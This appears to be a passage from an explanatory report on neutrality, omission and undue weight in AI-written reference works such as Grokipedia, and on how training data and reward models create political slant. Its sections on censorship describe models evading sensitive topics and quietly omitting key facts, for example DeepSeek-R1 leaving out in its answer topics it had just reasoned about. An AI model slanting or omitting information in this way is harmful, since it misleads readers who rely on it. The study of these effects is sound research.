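Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged neutrality. It compared the agent's article with the Wikipedia article and picked a winner on each of several criteria, with no ties allowed. The neutrality scores are therefore win rates, and a score of 50% means it picked the agent's article as often as Wikipedia's.

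| System | Neutrality win rate | Wikipedia facts covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 54.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 46.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Max Deep Research | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 26.1% | 30.8% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 24.9% | 25.1% |
| Grok Deep Search | 24.3% | 20.7% |

LangChain with GPT-5 had the highest neutrality score even though its articles lacked about four-fifths of Wikipedia's facts. The agent that covered the most facts was judged less neutral than Wikipedia about three-quarters of the time. Either the judge mostly responded to tone, or most of the missing facts were irrelevant to neutrality.

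The second explanation is plausible, because covering facts is different from covering viewpoints. In the one article that Wang and colleagues examined closely, on parasitic ants, the agents all gave the general definitions but missed details such as the number of genes. Omitting a gene count doesn't disadvantage any side in a dispute. Conversely, an article on the dam could cover 49 of 50 facts, such as its height, cost and turbines, but omit that farmers will lose their land. Its fact coverage would be 98%, but a significant view would be missing.

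Gemini 3 Pro's articles may have contained more of the facts than its coverage score suggests, because Wang and colleagues discarded any statement that cited the forbidden Wikipedia article, and 23% of the model's statements did. They did not test how many of the facts a second group of human writers would have included. The judge agreed with human annotators on 84% of 390 decisions, but these came from only ten pairs of articles and covered all of the writing criteria, not just neutrality.

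The agents wrote their articles between December 15 and 19, 2025, so the scores are a year old. Wang and colleagues designed the benchmark to be regularly updated with new articles, which would show whether newer agents leave out less.

### State-directed omission

A model may also leave things out because its developer, or a government, wants it to. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, distinguish hard censorship, in which a model refuses or returns an error, from soft censorship, in which it answers but omits or downplays key elements. Using six languages, they asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They found some censorship in models from all three regions, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience.

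China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions on Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from elsewhere, repeating each question in 100 conversations. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, compared with at most 2.8% for the others. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even with refusals excluded.

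Some of these answers left out key facts. When asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Pan and Xu counted replies that lacked the key facts as completely inaccurate. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models and about 8% for two other Chinese models. These rates don't capture every omission, because an answer that gave the key facts but left out the government's critics would not have been counted as completely inaccurate.

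The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests weaker technology was not the main cause. The gap was also larger than the one between Chinese and English prompts to the same model, so the language of the training data cannot explain all of it. Pan and Xu still caution that their study does not establish that regulation caused the gap.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning the model displays before answering. They asked it, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had censored articles. It gave no answer on 12 topics. On another 72, or 11%, the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the topic but the answer contained none. Neither happened on any of 20 topics unrelated to China.

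The model had just written about the subject, so ignorance doesn't explain those 72 answers. But most are probably better described as evasions, because an answer without a single keyword has usually changed the subject, and a reader would notice. To look for subtler gaps, Qiu and colleagues gave the reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared its answers with the originals. The original answers had fewer references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilization. The second model comes from the same company, so its answers could lack some of the same material.

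These omissions can spread to other models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues finding that DeepSeek-R1's censorship carried over to models that developers had trained on its output. A company elsewhere could use such a model to write a reference work without knowing what the model leaves out.

### Grokipedia's article on Elon Musk

Private owners can also have an interest in omissions. At an event for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Musk made a hand gesture that many people thought resembled a Nazi salute. He denounced Wikipedia for its description of it. NBC News later reported that Grokipedia's article on Musk did not mention the gesture, while Wikipedia's did.

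Leaving out the dispute over Musk's gesture meets the definition of an omission. News organizations had covered the dispute widely, it was relevant to a biography of Musk, and the article had room for it, since Grokipedia's entries tend to be longer than Wikipedia's. A neutral account could have reported who saw the gesture as a Nazi salute and how Musk responded, without calling it one.

The comparison doesn't show why the passage was missing. Musk has said that the Grokipedia team told Grok to start from Wikipedia's million most popular articles and change them, so Grok may have removed the incident from a text that included it. It could have done so because of an instruction, its training, or the sources it retrieved. Grok has rewritten much of the site since then, including a major revision in March 2026, so the current article may differ.

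## Undue weight and false balance

Wikipedia's rule of due weight is that an article should give a view or fact space and prominence in proportion to its standing in reliable sources. Giving it more or less than that is undue weight. If Grok had restored the dispute over Musk's gesture to its article on him, the dispute could still have received undue weight. A clause near the end would probably be too little for something so widely reported, and half the article would be too much.

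A view's due weight doesn't depend on how many members of the public hold it. Suppose a third of a country's adults believe that a vaccine causes a disease, but researchers have shown that it doesn't. An article on the vaccine may report that many people hold the belief, if reliable sources have covered this, but the belief's popularity doesn't justify including it in the account of what causes the disease.

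The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteer community, describes the policy's aim as "a faithful and proportional summary of what the best available sources say" rather than balance, so due weight does not mean equal space. Presenting a weakly supported view as the equal of a well supported one is a kind of undue weight called false balance.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose reliable sources give 90% of their coverage of a question to view A, 8% to view B and 2% to view C. To measure how far an article is from due weight, take the difference between each view's share of the article and its share of the coverage, ignore the signs, add the differences up, and halve the total:

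distance = ½ × (|difference for A| + |difference for B| + |difference for C|)

Halving avoids double counting, since any space one view gains is taken from another. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and a distance of 0.25 means an editor would have to reassign a quarter of the article.

An article that gives each view a third is off by 56.7 points for A, 25.3 for B and 31.3 for C. Half the sum of these errors is 56.7 points, or 0.57. An article that gives everything to A is off by 10, 8 and 2 points, and half that sum is 10 points, or 0.10.

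| Article | A | B | C | Distance from due weight | Views included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal space | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.57 | 3 of 3 |
| Only the main view | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 | 1 of 3 |
| Too much room for B | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.10 | 3 of 3 |

The article that covers only A scores much better than the one with equal space, but it omits two views. Omitting C may be acceptable, because a view with 2% of the coverage could be one of the tiny-minority views that Jimmy Wales's test would exclude. Omitting B is harder to defend if B has prominent adherents. The last article includes all three views but has the same distance as the one that covers only A. Because distance doesn't show whether an article omits a view, it has to be reported together with coverage, the share of views that appear at all.

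To check a real article for balance, someone would first have to assign each passage to a view and then choose what to compare the article with. Johnson and colleagues point out that researchers can use the sources an article already cites or look for a wider set. This choice can decide the result, because an article on the dam that cited only the builders' reports could match them perfectly and still be lopsided.

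### Order, headings and detail

An article can give a view weight in some ways that a word count misses. Readers pay more attention to citations near the top of an article, according to research that Johnson and colleagues cite, so a view in the introduction probably reaches more people than the same words further down. A heading also adds weight by putting a view in the table of contents. If one side gets names, dates and quotations and the other gets "critics disagree", the first will seem better founded even if both get three sentences.

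A biography can give an event undue weight even if its tone is calm and a fact-checker can confirm every sentence. For example, a biologist's research on river fish might have appeared in textbooks and newspapers for thirty years, while a local paper ran two stories about her quarrel with a neighbor over a fence. A biography that spent half its length on the quarrel would give it undue weight. A model that writes from search results could easily make this mistake, since the local stories may be free to read and full of quotable detail while much of the research is behind a paywall.

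How much space a view deserves also depends on the article's subject. An article about the belief that the Earth is flat rightly spends most of its length on that belief, as long as it makes clear that the belief is false. An article called "Vaccines and autism" can likewise describe the supposed link at length if it explains that large studies have found none. False balance can also occur in a single sentence. "Some scientists think vaccines cause autism, while others disagree" gives both sides equal space and suggests that the profession is split.

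A reference work can give undue weight to one side even when each of its articles is balanced. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a site that has articles on the notable negative events of only one side of a controversy. They add that editors often move a long section into its own article, so a view that gets one paragraph in the main article may have several pages elsewhere. A researcher who measured only the main article would underestimate the weight the site gives that view.

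### The argument for due weight

The case for the rule can be set out in five premises:

1. An article has limited room, and readers take the room a view gets as a sign of how much support it has.
2. A reference work should make that sign accurate.
3. Its writers should not judge the evidence themselves, because most of them are not specialists and readers cannot check their judgment.
4. A view's standing in reliable sources is a good guide to how well supported it is.
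5. People who disagree about a topic can still agree on which sources are reliable.

If all five are true, writers should give each view room according to its standing in reliable sources.

Few people would reject the first two for an encyclopedia. Giving all views equal space would lead readers to think that geographers are divided over the shape of the Earth. The third still applies, even though models can now assess some kinds of evidence well, because readers can't tell a model's good judgment from its bad judgment without looking at the sources.

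The fourth premise is true only with qualifications. Newspapers write more about ongoing disputes than about settled questions, and many websites may repeat one press release. The rule therefore refers to a view's standing, not just to the number of articles that mention it.

The fifth is the weakest, and most serious criticism of Wikipedia's neutrality is aimed at it.

### Which sources count as reliable

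The fifth premise holds well enough for much of an encyclopedia. Johnson and colleagues write that sources on many historical events and scientific topics tend to agree on the major points, and to identify the schools of thought where they disagree. The premise holds less well for current controversies, where editors may disagree about which sources to use.

The English Wikipedia has a page called Perennial Sources, which summarizes past discussions of outlets that editors often argue about and sorts the outlets into categories such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted". Wikipedia has no list of approved sources, and many of the judgments on this page come with conditions. For example, editors generally accept a *Forbes* article only if a staff member wrote it, and they accept HuffPost except on politics.

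Larry Sanger sees a leftward lean in Wikipedia's coverage of crime, religion and climate change, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in *Political Bias at Wikipedia and in AI* (2025), a piece on the conservative commentary site Hot Air. Sanger has also argued that editors should treat *The Epoch Times*, a right-wing American newspaper, as reliable. Renée DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, treats this proposal as a serious bid for influence, because whoever controls which sources Wikipedia considers reliable also controls what machines, and then people, learn.

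Critics worry that the due weight rule is circular. If left-leaning editors judge conservative outlets unreliable, conservative views will get little coverage in the remaining sources, and the rule will then require editors to give those views little room. The resulting article could be slanted even if everyone followed the rule correctly.

The invented figures from the worked example show how much can depend on the choice of sources. Suppose there were 100 articles, each supporting one view. Editors might then accept several new outlets, which have together published 10 articles supporting A and 40 supporting C. Or they might keep the original sources but count 50 of the articles supporting A as one, because all 50 reprint the same press release.

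| Sources counted | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original 100 articles | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| With 50 articles from newly accepted outlets | 67% | 5% | 28% |
| Original articles, counting the press release once | 80% | 16% | 4% |

With the new outlets included, C changes from a view that an article could omit to one that deserves more than a quarter of the article, though nobody has done any new research. An article that perfectly matched the original sources would now be at a distance of 0.26 from due weight. Counting the press release once doubles B's share.

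Wikipedia's defenders can partly answer this criticism by noting that editors may exclude an outlet for habitually misrepresenting facts, but not for its politics. Editors' refusal to rely on the political coverage of HuffPost, a left-leaning outlet, is some evidence that they don't apply this rule only to the right. They also make these judgments in public, where critics can challenge them.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish two ways an article's sources can become slanted. News organizations may cover a subject unevenly, or Wikipedia's editors may choose unevenly from the published coverage. Editors are responsible only for the second, and the two problems have different remedies. Counting left-leaning and right-leaning citations in Wikipedia is not enough to tell which has happened.

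This reply shows that the rule as written doesn't favor a side, but one example about HuffPost can't show whether editors apply it evenly. The reply also offers little to a reader who believes that the press and universities as a whole lean left, since a faithful summary of their work would reproduce the lean. A better test would have people of different politics compare the error rates of accepted and rejected outlets without knowing which outlet published each story.

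Still, the argument for due weight holds even if not everyone agrees about sources, as long as there is a way to judge a source by something other than its opinion on the question at hand, such as how often it gets checkable facts wrong and whether it corrects its errors. *The Epoch Times* could earn acceptance by that standard, but not just because an article seemed to need another conservative source.

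### The sources Grokipedia cites

Researchers can use Grokipedia to study how sources change when a different writer covers the same topics. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of the launch edition, version 0.1, with Wikipedia, using 883,858 articles downloaded between October 28 and 30, 2025. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, but did this research independently.

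In one collection of Grokipedia articles, 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia, and these were very close to the originals. The rest differed more and were concentrated in subjects such as politics, history, religion and biography. Among 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia editors list as controversial, 93% had no such notice. Grok seems to have rewritten most heavily on the subjects where the weight given to each view matters most.

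Triedman and Mantzarlis then checked the citations against the Perennial Sources page. "Generally reliable" sources made up 12.7% of citations on Wikipedia and 7.7% on Grokipedia. "Generally unreliable" sources made up 2.9% on Wikipedia and 5.4% on Grokipedia, and blacklisted sources made up 0.04% and about 0.1%, respectively.

The fall in the share of reliable sources does not by itself show that Grokipedia's sourcing is worse. The page rates only 880 websites, chosen because editors often argue about them, so it tends to leave out sources whose reliability few people dispute, such as chemistry journals. If Grok had replaced a newspaper article with a journal article, the share of "generally reliable" citations would have fallen. But that can't explain why the share of unreliable sources nearly doubled. Among citations rated either reliable or unreliable, Wikipedia had about two unreliable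 sources for every ten reliable ones, and Grokipedia had seven.

Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with scores that other researchers had made by combining several expert ratings of news sites, since using Wikipedia's own disputed ratings to judge its rival may seem unfair. The pattern was similar, with 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's going to sites with high scores. The result therefore doesn't depend on Wikipedia's editors alone, though it won't persuade somebody who distrusts both the editors and the experts.

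The finding that drew the most attention was that Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. All the websites with very low scores together accounted for 12,522 of Grokipedia's citations, or 0.03%. That implies a total of about 42 million citations, of which about one in a million were to Stormfront.

A count of citations also doesn't show how an article uses a source. An article about Stormfront might properly cite the forum for what its members say about themselves. The "Clinton body count" article, about a conspiracy theory that falsely links Bill and Hillary Clinton to several people's deaths, is a clearer case of undue weight. *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*, published by Indicator, which Mantzarlis writes for, quotes the article's description of InfoWars's lists of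 deaths as reporting that "sustained and expanded" the theory. The passage attributes the lists to InfoWars, but Triedman and Mantzarlis found that it didn't explain how unreliable InfoWars is, so a reader could take the lists as independent support for the theory.

Controversial articles had the most of these sources. On Grokipedia, 85.5% of them cited at least one generally unreliable source and 21.7% cited a blacklisted one. Article length inflates both figures, since longer articles have more citations and so more chances to include a bad one. In *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, PolitiFact's review of the same version, Loreben Tuquero (2025) found weaker sourcing, including citations of Instagram videos, where articles departed from Wikipedia's.

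#### Kinds of source

In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) examined what kinds of source the two encyclopedias rely on. In September 2026, when the site was still labelled version 0.2, they collected 1,000 pairs of articles on topics from Wikipedia's most frequently revised pages. They used a model to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight categories.

News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. This gap was widest in articles on history and society, where academic work averaged 36% of citations on Wikipedia and 14% on Grokipedia. Grokipedia's share of citations to think tanks and other non-profit organizations was 2.7 times Wikipedia's, and its share to user-generated material, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's.

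This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. The main reason is probably that they classified websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the cited works. Wikipedia's editors often cite a scholarly book through a scan on Google Books or the Internet Archive, or with no link at all, and a count of academic websites misses those citations. Triedman and Mantzarlis also covered almost all of Grokipedia, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues covered only heavily edited topics.

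Mehdizadeh and colleagues warn that their categories don't rank sources by reliability, and that Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard. A think tank's report can be more careful than a newspaper story. But the mix of sources can affect how much weight an article gives each position. Advocacy groups publish a great deal on the subjects where they have a position, so a writer who draws on their output in proportion to its volume will give the best-funded positions the most room. The study didn't test whether this happened in the articles' text.

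The classification worked well for clear cases but poorly for borderline ones. Two models agreed on 82% of a test sample. On the rest, two human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time, so small differences between categories such as news and opinion may not be meaningful.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues also had November 2025 copies of 69 Grokipedia articles. By September 2026, the share of news among these articles' citations had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, while the academic share had hardly changed, from 9.9% to 10.4%. In the full set of 1,000 articles, 29 cited Grokipedia itself, a total of 269 times. Such citations can make a view seem better supported than it is, because one unsupported sentence becomes the source for another.

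#### The politics of news sources

*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examines the political leaning of the news outlets each site cites. It compares 17,790 pairs of articles on Wikipedia's most-edited topics, using copies of Grokipedia from November 2025, when version 0.2 replaced version 0.1.

The pairs fell into two groups, with very similar articles in 34% of them and substantially different articles in the other 66%. This is more rewriting than expected from the whole site, where 56% of articles are adapted, but it fits Triedman and Mantzarlis's finding that Grok mostly rewrote Wikipedia's best articles and left the short, neglected ones unchanged.

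Mohammadi and Yasseri gave each article a political score by averaging published scores for the outlets it cited. The scores hardly differed in the similar pairs. In the others, Grokipedia's sources were further to the right on average, with the largest shift in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. But many individual articles shifted to the left, and even in this group the news sources Grokipedia cited most often still leaned left overall.

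The data show where the two sites stand relative to each other, not relative to due weight, so they can't refute a critic of Wikipedia who accepts all of this and calls the shift a correction. The scores are also indirect, because they come from the politics of the people who share an outlet's stories on social media, and they don't cover academic books or government reports. Johnson and colleagues add that bias varies a lot between stories in the same outlet. They cite a study of 29 million Wikipedia citations in which researchers could attach a political score to only 16.6%.

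### Weight in single articles

Someone has to read an article to establish that it gives a view too much space, because counting its sources can't show this. Journalists read Grokipedia articles in the weeks after the site's launch, and their findings concern version 0.1.

Reviewers at The Verge found that articles on vaccines and autism, climate change, COVID-19, and race and intelligence gave credence to ideas that the scientific consensus rejects. LGBTQ Nation pointed to an article on "HIV/AIDS skepticism" that treated the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS as a legitimate scientific critique. An encyclopedia can cover that claim, as it can cover the flat Earth, but it creates false balance when it presents the claim as one side of an open scientific question.

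Grokipedia's article on Adolf Hitler shows how the order of material affects its weight. Matteo Wong wrote in *The Atlantic* that the article put Hitler's "rapid economic achievements" ahead of the Holocaust. NBC News found that Wikipedia's article mentions the Holocaust in its first paragraph, while Grokipedia's did so only after about 13,000 words. That is longer than the average Grokipedia article in Mehdizadeh and colleagues' sample, which had fewer than 12,000 words. Checking only for omissions would miss this problem, because the article did mention the Holocaust, but at a point few readers would have reached.

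Other reporters linked the weight Grokipedia's articles gave to different views to the sources they cited. The Texas news site Chron found that Grokipedia often cited Republican bloggers and advocacy groups in the state, and that its coverage of Texas history tended to play down slavery. Wong noticed that the article on Russia's invasion of Ukraine repeatedly cited the Kremlin's website. Those citations would be appropriate if they only supported statements of the Russian government's position, but Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, found that Grokipedia treated Russian talking points on the war more favorably than Wikipedia did. Meduza also found it less openly propagandistic than Ruwiki, a Kremlin-friendly copy of Wikipedia.

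Triedman and Mantzarlis read two politicians' biographies on Grokipedia that differed greatly from Wikipedia's versions. The one on the American congresswoman Pramila Jayapal mentioned "notable controversies" in its introduction, and the one on Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, emphasized criticism of his earlier career as a prosecutor, including an accusation that Musk himself had made. They had the impression that Grok often made controversies more prominent, but said that establishing this would take more work. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, which has models rate politicians' biographies, mentions earlier research that instead found more praise and less emphasis on controversy in some political articles.

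The journalists' examples are good evidence about the articles they read but poor evidence about the other 880,000, because reporters chose subjects where they expected trouble. Many of the articles have also changed since, including in the March 2026 revision. *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta*, a Lawfare discussion (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), reported that the site's review of suggested edits had frozen around April 24, with more than 13,000 suggestions waiting. Readers who objected to an article's proportions had no way to get it fixed until updates resumed in September.

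Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, assessed Grokipedia in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), published in November after the release of version 0.3. He found two entries about himself, one of which merged his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. He called the articles badly written and "ridiculously long", but he also thought that Grokipedia "can also provide balance to articles that need it", citing a section on criticisms and controversies in the article about him.

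Adair is credible on this point because few people ask for more criticism of themselves. If reliable sources had published significant criticism of his work and Wikipedia's article left it out, Grokipedia corrected an omission. Adair was impressed by how well AI finds tidbits in obscure corners of the internet, but he also complained of superfluous details. A model that finds every minor complaint about a person may include them all and give them undue weight. A separate criticism section makes this more likely, because the model has to find something to put under the heading.

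## Slant learned in training

An unlucky search may explain why one article dwells on a minor complaint, but if hundreds of a model's articles lean the same way, the cause is more likely something they share, such as the model's training. Pretraining and post-training can each produce a slant that nobody intended.

### How frequencies become a slant

Suppose 70% of the texts about a dam present it as flood protection and 30% present it as a threat to farmland, and nothing earlier in a text shows which is coming. During pretraining, the network pays a penalty for each text equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If it gives the flood framing a probability of q, its average penalty is:

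penalty = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

The penalty is 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.61 when q is 0.7, and 0.76 when q is 0.9. It is lowest when q is exactly 0.7, so training pushes the network to match the frequencies in its data.

A setting called temperature affects how often the model writes each framing. The system raises every probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 keeps the 70 to 30 split. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities to give 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. If the system always takes the most likely option, every article gets the flood framing, even though 30% of the data used the other one.

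Even the 70 to 30 split would not be neutral, because 70 out of 100 articles would present the dam only as protection and the other 30 only as a threat. The split also reflects the number of texts on each side, regardless of their reliability.

### How ratings shift the split

In post-training, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. A number called β sets the strength of that penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty follows a simple rule:

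new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the reward model scores the flood framing one point higher, and β is 0.5. Since exp(1/0.5) is about 7.4, the flood framing's weight rises from 0.7 to 5.2 while the farmland framing's stays at 0.3. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.05.

| Model and setting | Flood protection | Threat to farmland |
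| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained, temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Pretrained, temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Pretrained, always the likeliest option | 100% | 0% |
| Reward favors flood framing by 1, temperature 1 | 95% | 5% |
| Reward favors farmland framing by 1, temperature 1 | 24% | 76% |

The last row shows that a reward can reverse the majority in the data. Raters who don't care about dams could cause this if they like optimistic answers and the flood framing sounds more optimistic. A small preference can have a large effect if β is also small, because the effect depends only on the ratio of the two.

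These calculations show how a slant can grow, but they leave out too much to show how large it is in any real model. A model writes word by word, with the temperature applied to each word, rather than choosing a framing in one step. The prompt also matters, since a request for an encyclopedia entry makes the model draw more on encyclopedic texts than on forum posts. Developers filter their data and use some documents more than once, so the frequencies in the training data differ from those on the web. Post-training usually stops short of the ideal trade-off, and some methods don't use a separate reward model.

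### The politics of training data

Few developers publish their training data, so researchers can examine it for only a few models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) covers OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose data do not overlap. The researchers took large samples from six datasets and had two other language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

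| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.5 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

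Most documents had no political leaning, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data had less political content but a stronger imbalance. The labeling probably didn't create this imbalance, because in a test on news articles, the labeling models missed more of the left-leaning articles than of the right-leaning ones. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may therefore be higher.

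The ratios do not measure how far the data depart from due weight, because a document can lean left or right and still be accurate. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what their data contain. They do not argue for equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents.

Researchers compared the political positions in the training data with those of the models. They measured how far the documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration, and how far each model agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides. The two sets of positions had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already about 0.91 before post-training and rose only to 0.96 after the model trained on example answers.

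This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It is based on eight policies per model, and it was not statistically significant for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers. The positions in the different pretraining datasets also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. Falcon 2 would therefore probably match Pythia's data almost as well as its own, so we cannot conclude from this result that a model's views came from the particular texts it learned from. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment is needed to show that changing the data would change the model.

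### State media and the language of the question

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran such an experiment as part of a study of Chinese state media. They first searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that also appeared in news articles the government had scripted or had promoted on an official study app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

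Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of this material.

Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B, a small open model, additional pretraining on Chinese documents. One version trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news on similar topics from state-controlled media, and a third on other Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favorable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country.

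The experiment shows that such text can change how a model describes a government. It doesn't show how much such text has changed commercial models, because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese beforehand and the new articles came in one concentrated batch. Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs of the same influence.

Models' answers can change with the language of the question, which is one sign that they learn slant in training. Models draw more heavily on Chinese texts when answering in Chinese, so their answers partly reflect what is common in those texts. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants judged the answer to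 the Chinese-language question more favorable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time.

Waight and colleagues then studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less press freedom a country had, the more prompts in its language tended to draw answers favorable to its government, compared with prompts in English. They repeated their tests of commercial models on the newest models available at publication, and the results held.

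These differences may have causes other than government control. People may write more favorably about their own country without pressure, and even the ordinary web text in the experiment made Llama 2 more favorable to China's government. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their results could have a more innocent explanation, but argue that state influence best explains them together. The experiment supports this, since scripted news had a larger effect than other news on similar events. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, should let researchers look for similar material from many other governments.

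A government can also change how often a view appears in training data by silencing people who disagree. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points out that Russian law effectively criminalizes public disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights. Russian web pages on the subject therefore overrepresent the state's view. TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training data and knew of no earlier model whose developers had done so. Developers who build such a filter must decide which sources to trust, as Wikipedia's editors do.

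If a chatbot searches the web, its answers may differ between languages partly because of the sources it finds, and not only because of its training. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined AI systems' citations of news outlets in the country a question came from. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of these citations when the question was in the country's own language and 6.0% when it was in English.

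### Leanings in reward models

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models for political leanings. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of short political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human ratings all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. By the rule above, a language model trained with such scores would shift to the left.

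To test whether raters' opinions caused the slant, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts and falsehoods, including science questions and common knowledge, and removed the few examples that touched on politics. They trained three sizes of model on each set. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

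The lean varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on climate, energy and labor unions, and right-leaning ones on taxes. Fulay and colleagues checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared patterns of wording, such as using "not" more often. Such patterns could explain the result for only one of the four sets, and they did not identify the cause.

The lean may be partly because some of the left-leaning statements are better supported, especially on climate. A reward model that scores a true statement above a false one is working correctly, even if the two statements come from different parties. Better support would not explain a lean on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The reward models started from pretrained Pythia models, so some of the lean may come from pretraining. GPT-3.5 may also have made the left-leaning statements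 more convincing.

Developers can deliberately shift a model's leaning by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. According to Ceron and colleagues' review of earlier research, fine-tuning can make a model slightly less left-leaning, and a change made in one language also affects the model's answers in others.

### How models from different countries describe the same people

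Pretraining and post-training both shape the models people use. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared 19 such models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. They then asked the same model, in a new conversation, to judge from each description how favorably the writer seemed to view the person.

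The ratings depended on both the language of the prompt and the developer's region. Chinese models prompted in Chinese rated leaders from China, Russia, North Korea and the Soviet Union more favorably than American models prompted in English did. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably. Buyl and colleagues conclude from the effect of region that developers' choices, such as how they select data or carry out post-training, also affect the ratings.

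Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favorable to figures associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favorable to those associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model was more favorable to figures associated with central planning, and Alibaba's to those associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. These were 2024 versions, so the rankings may have changed.

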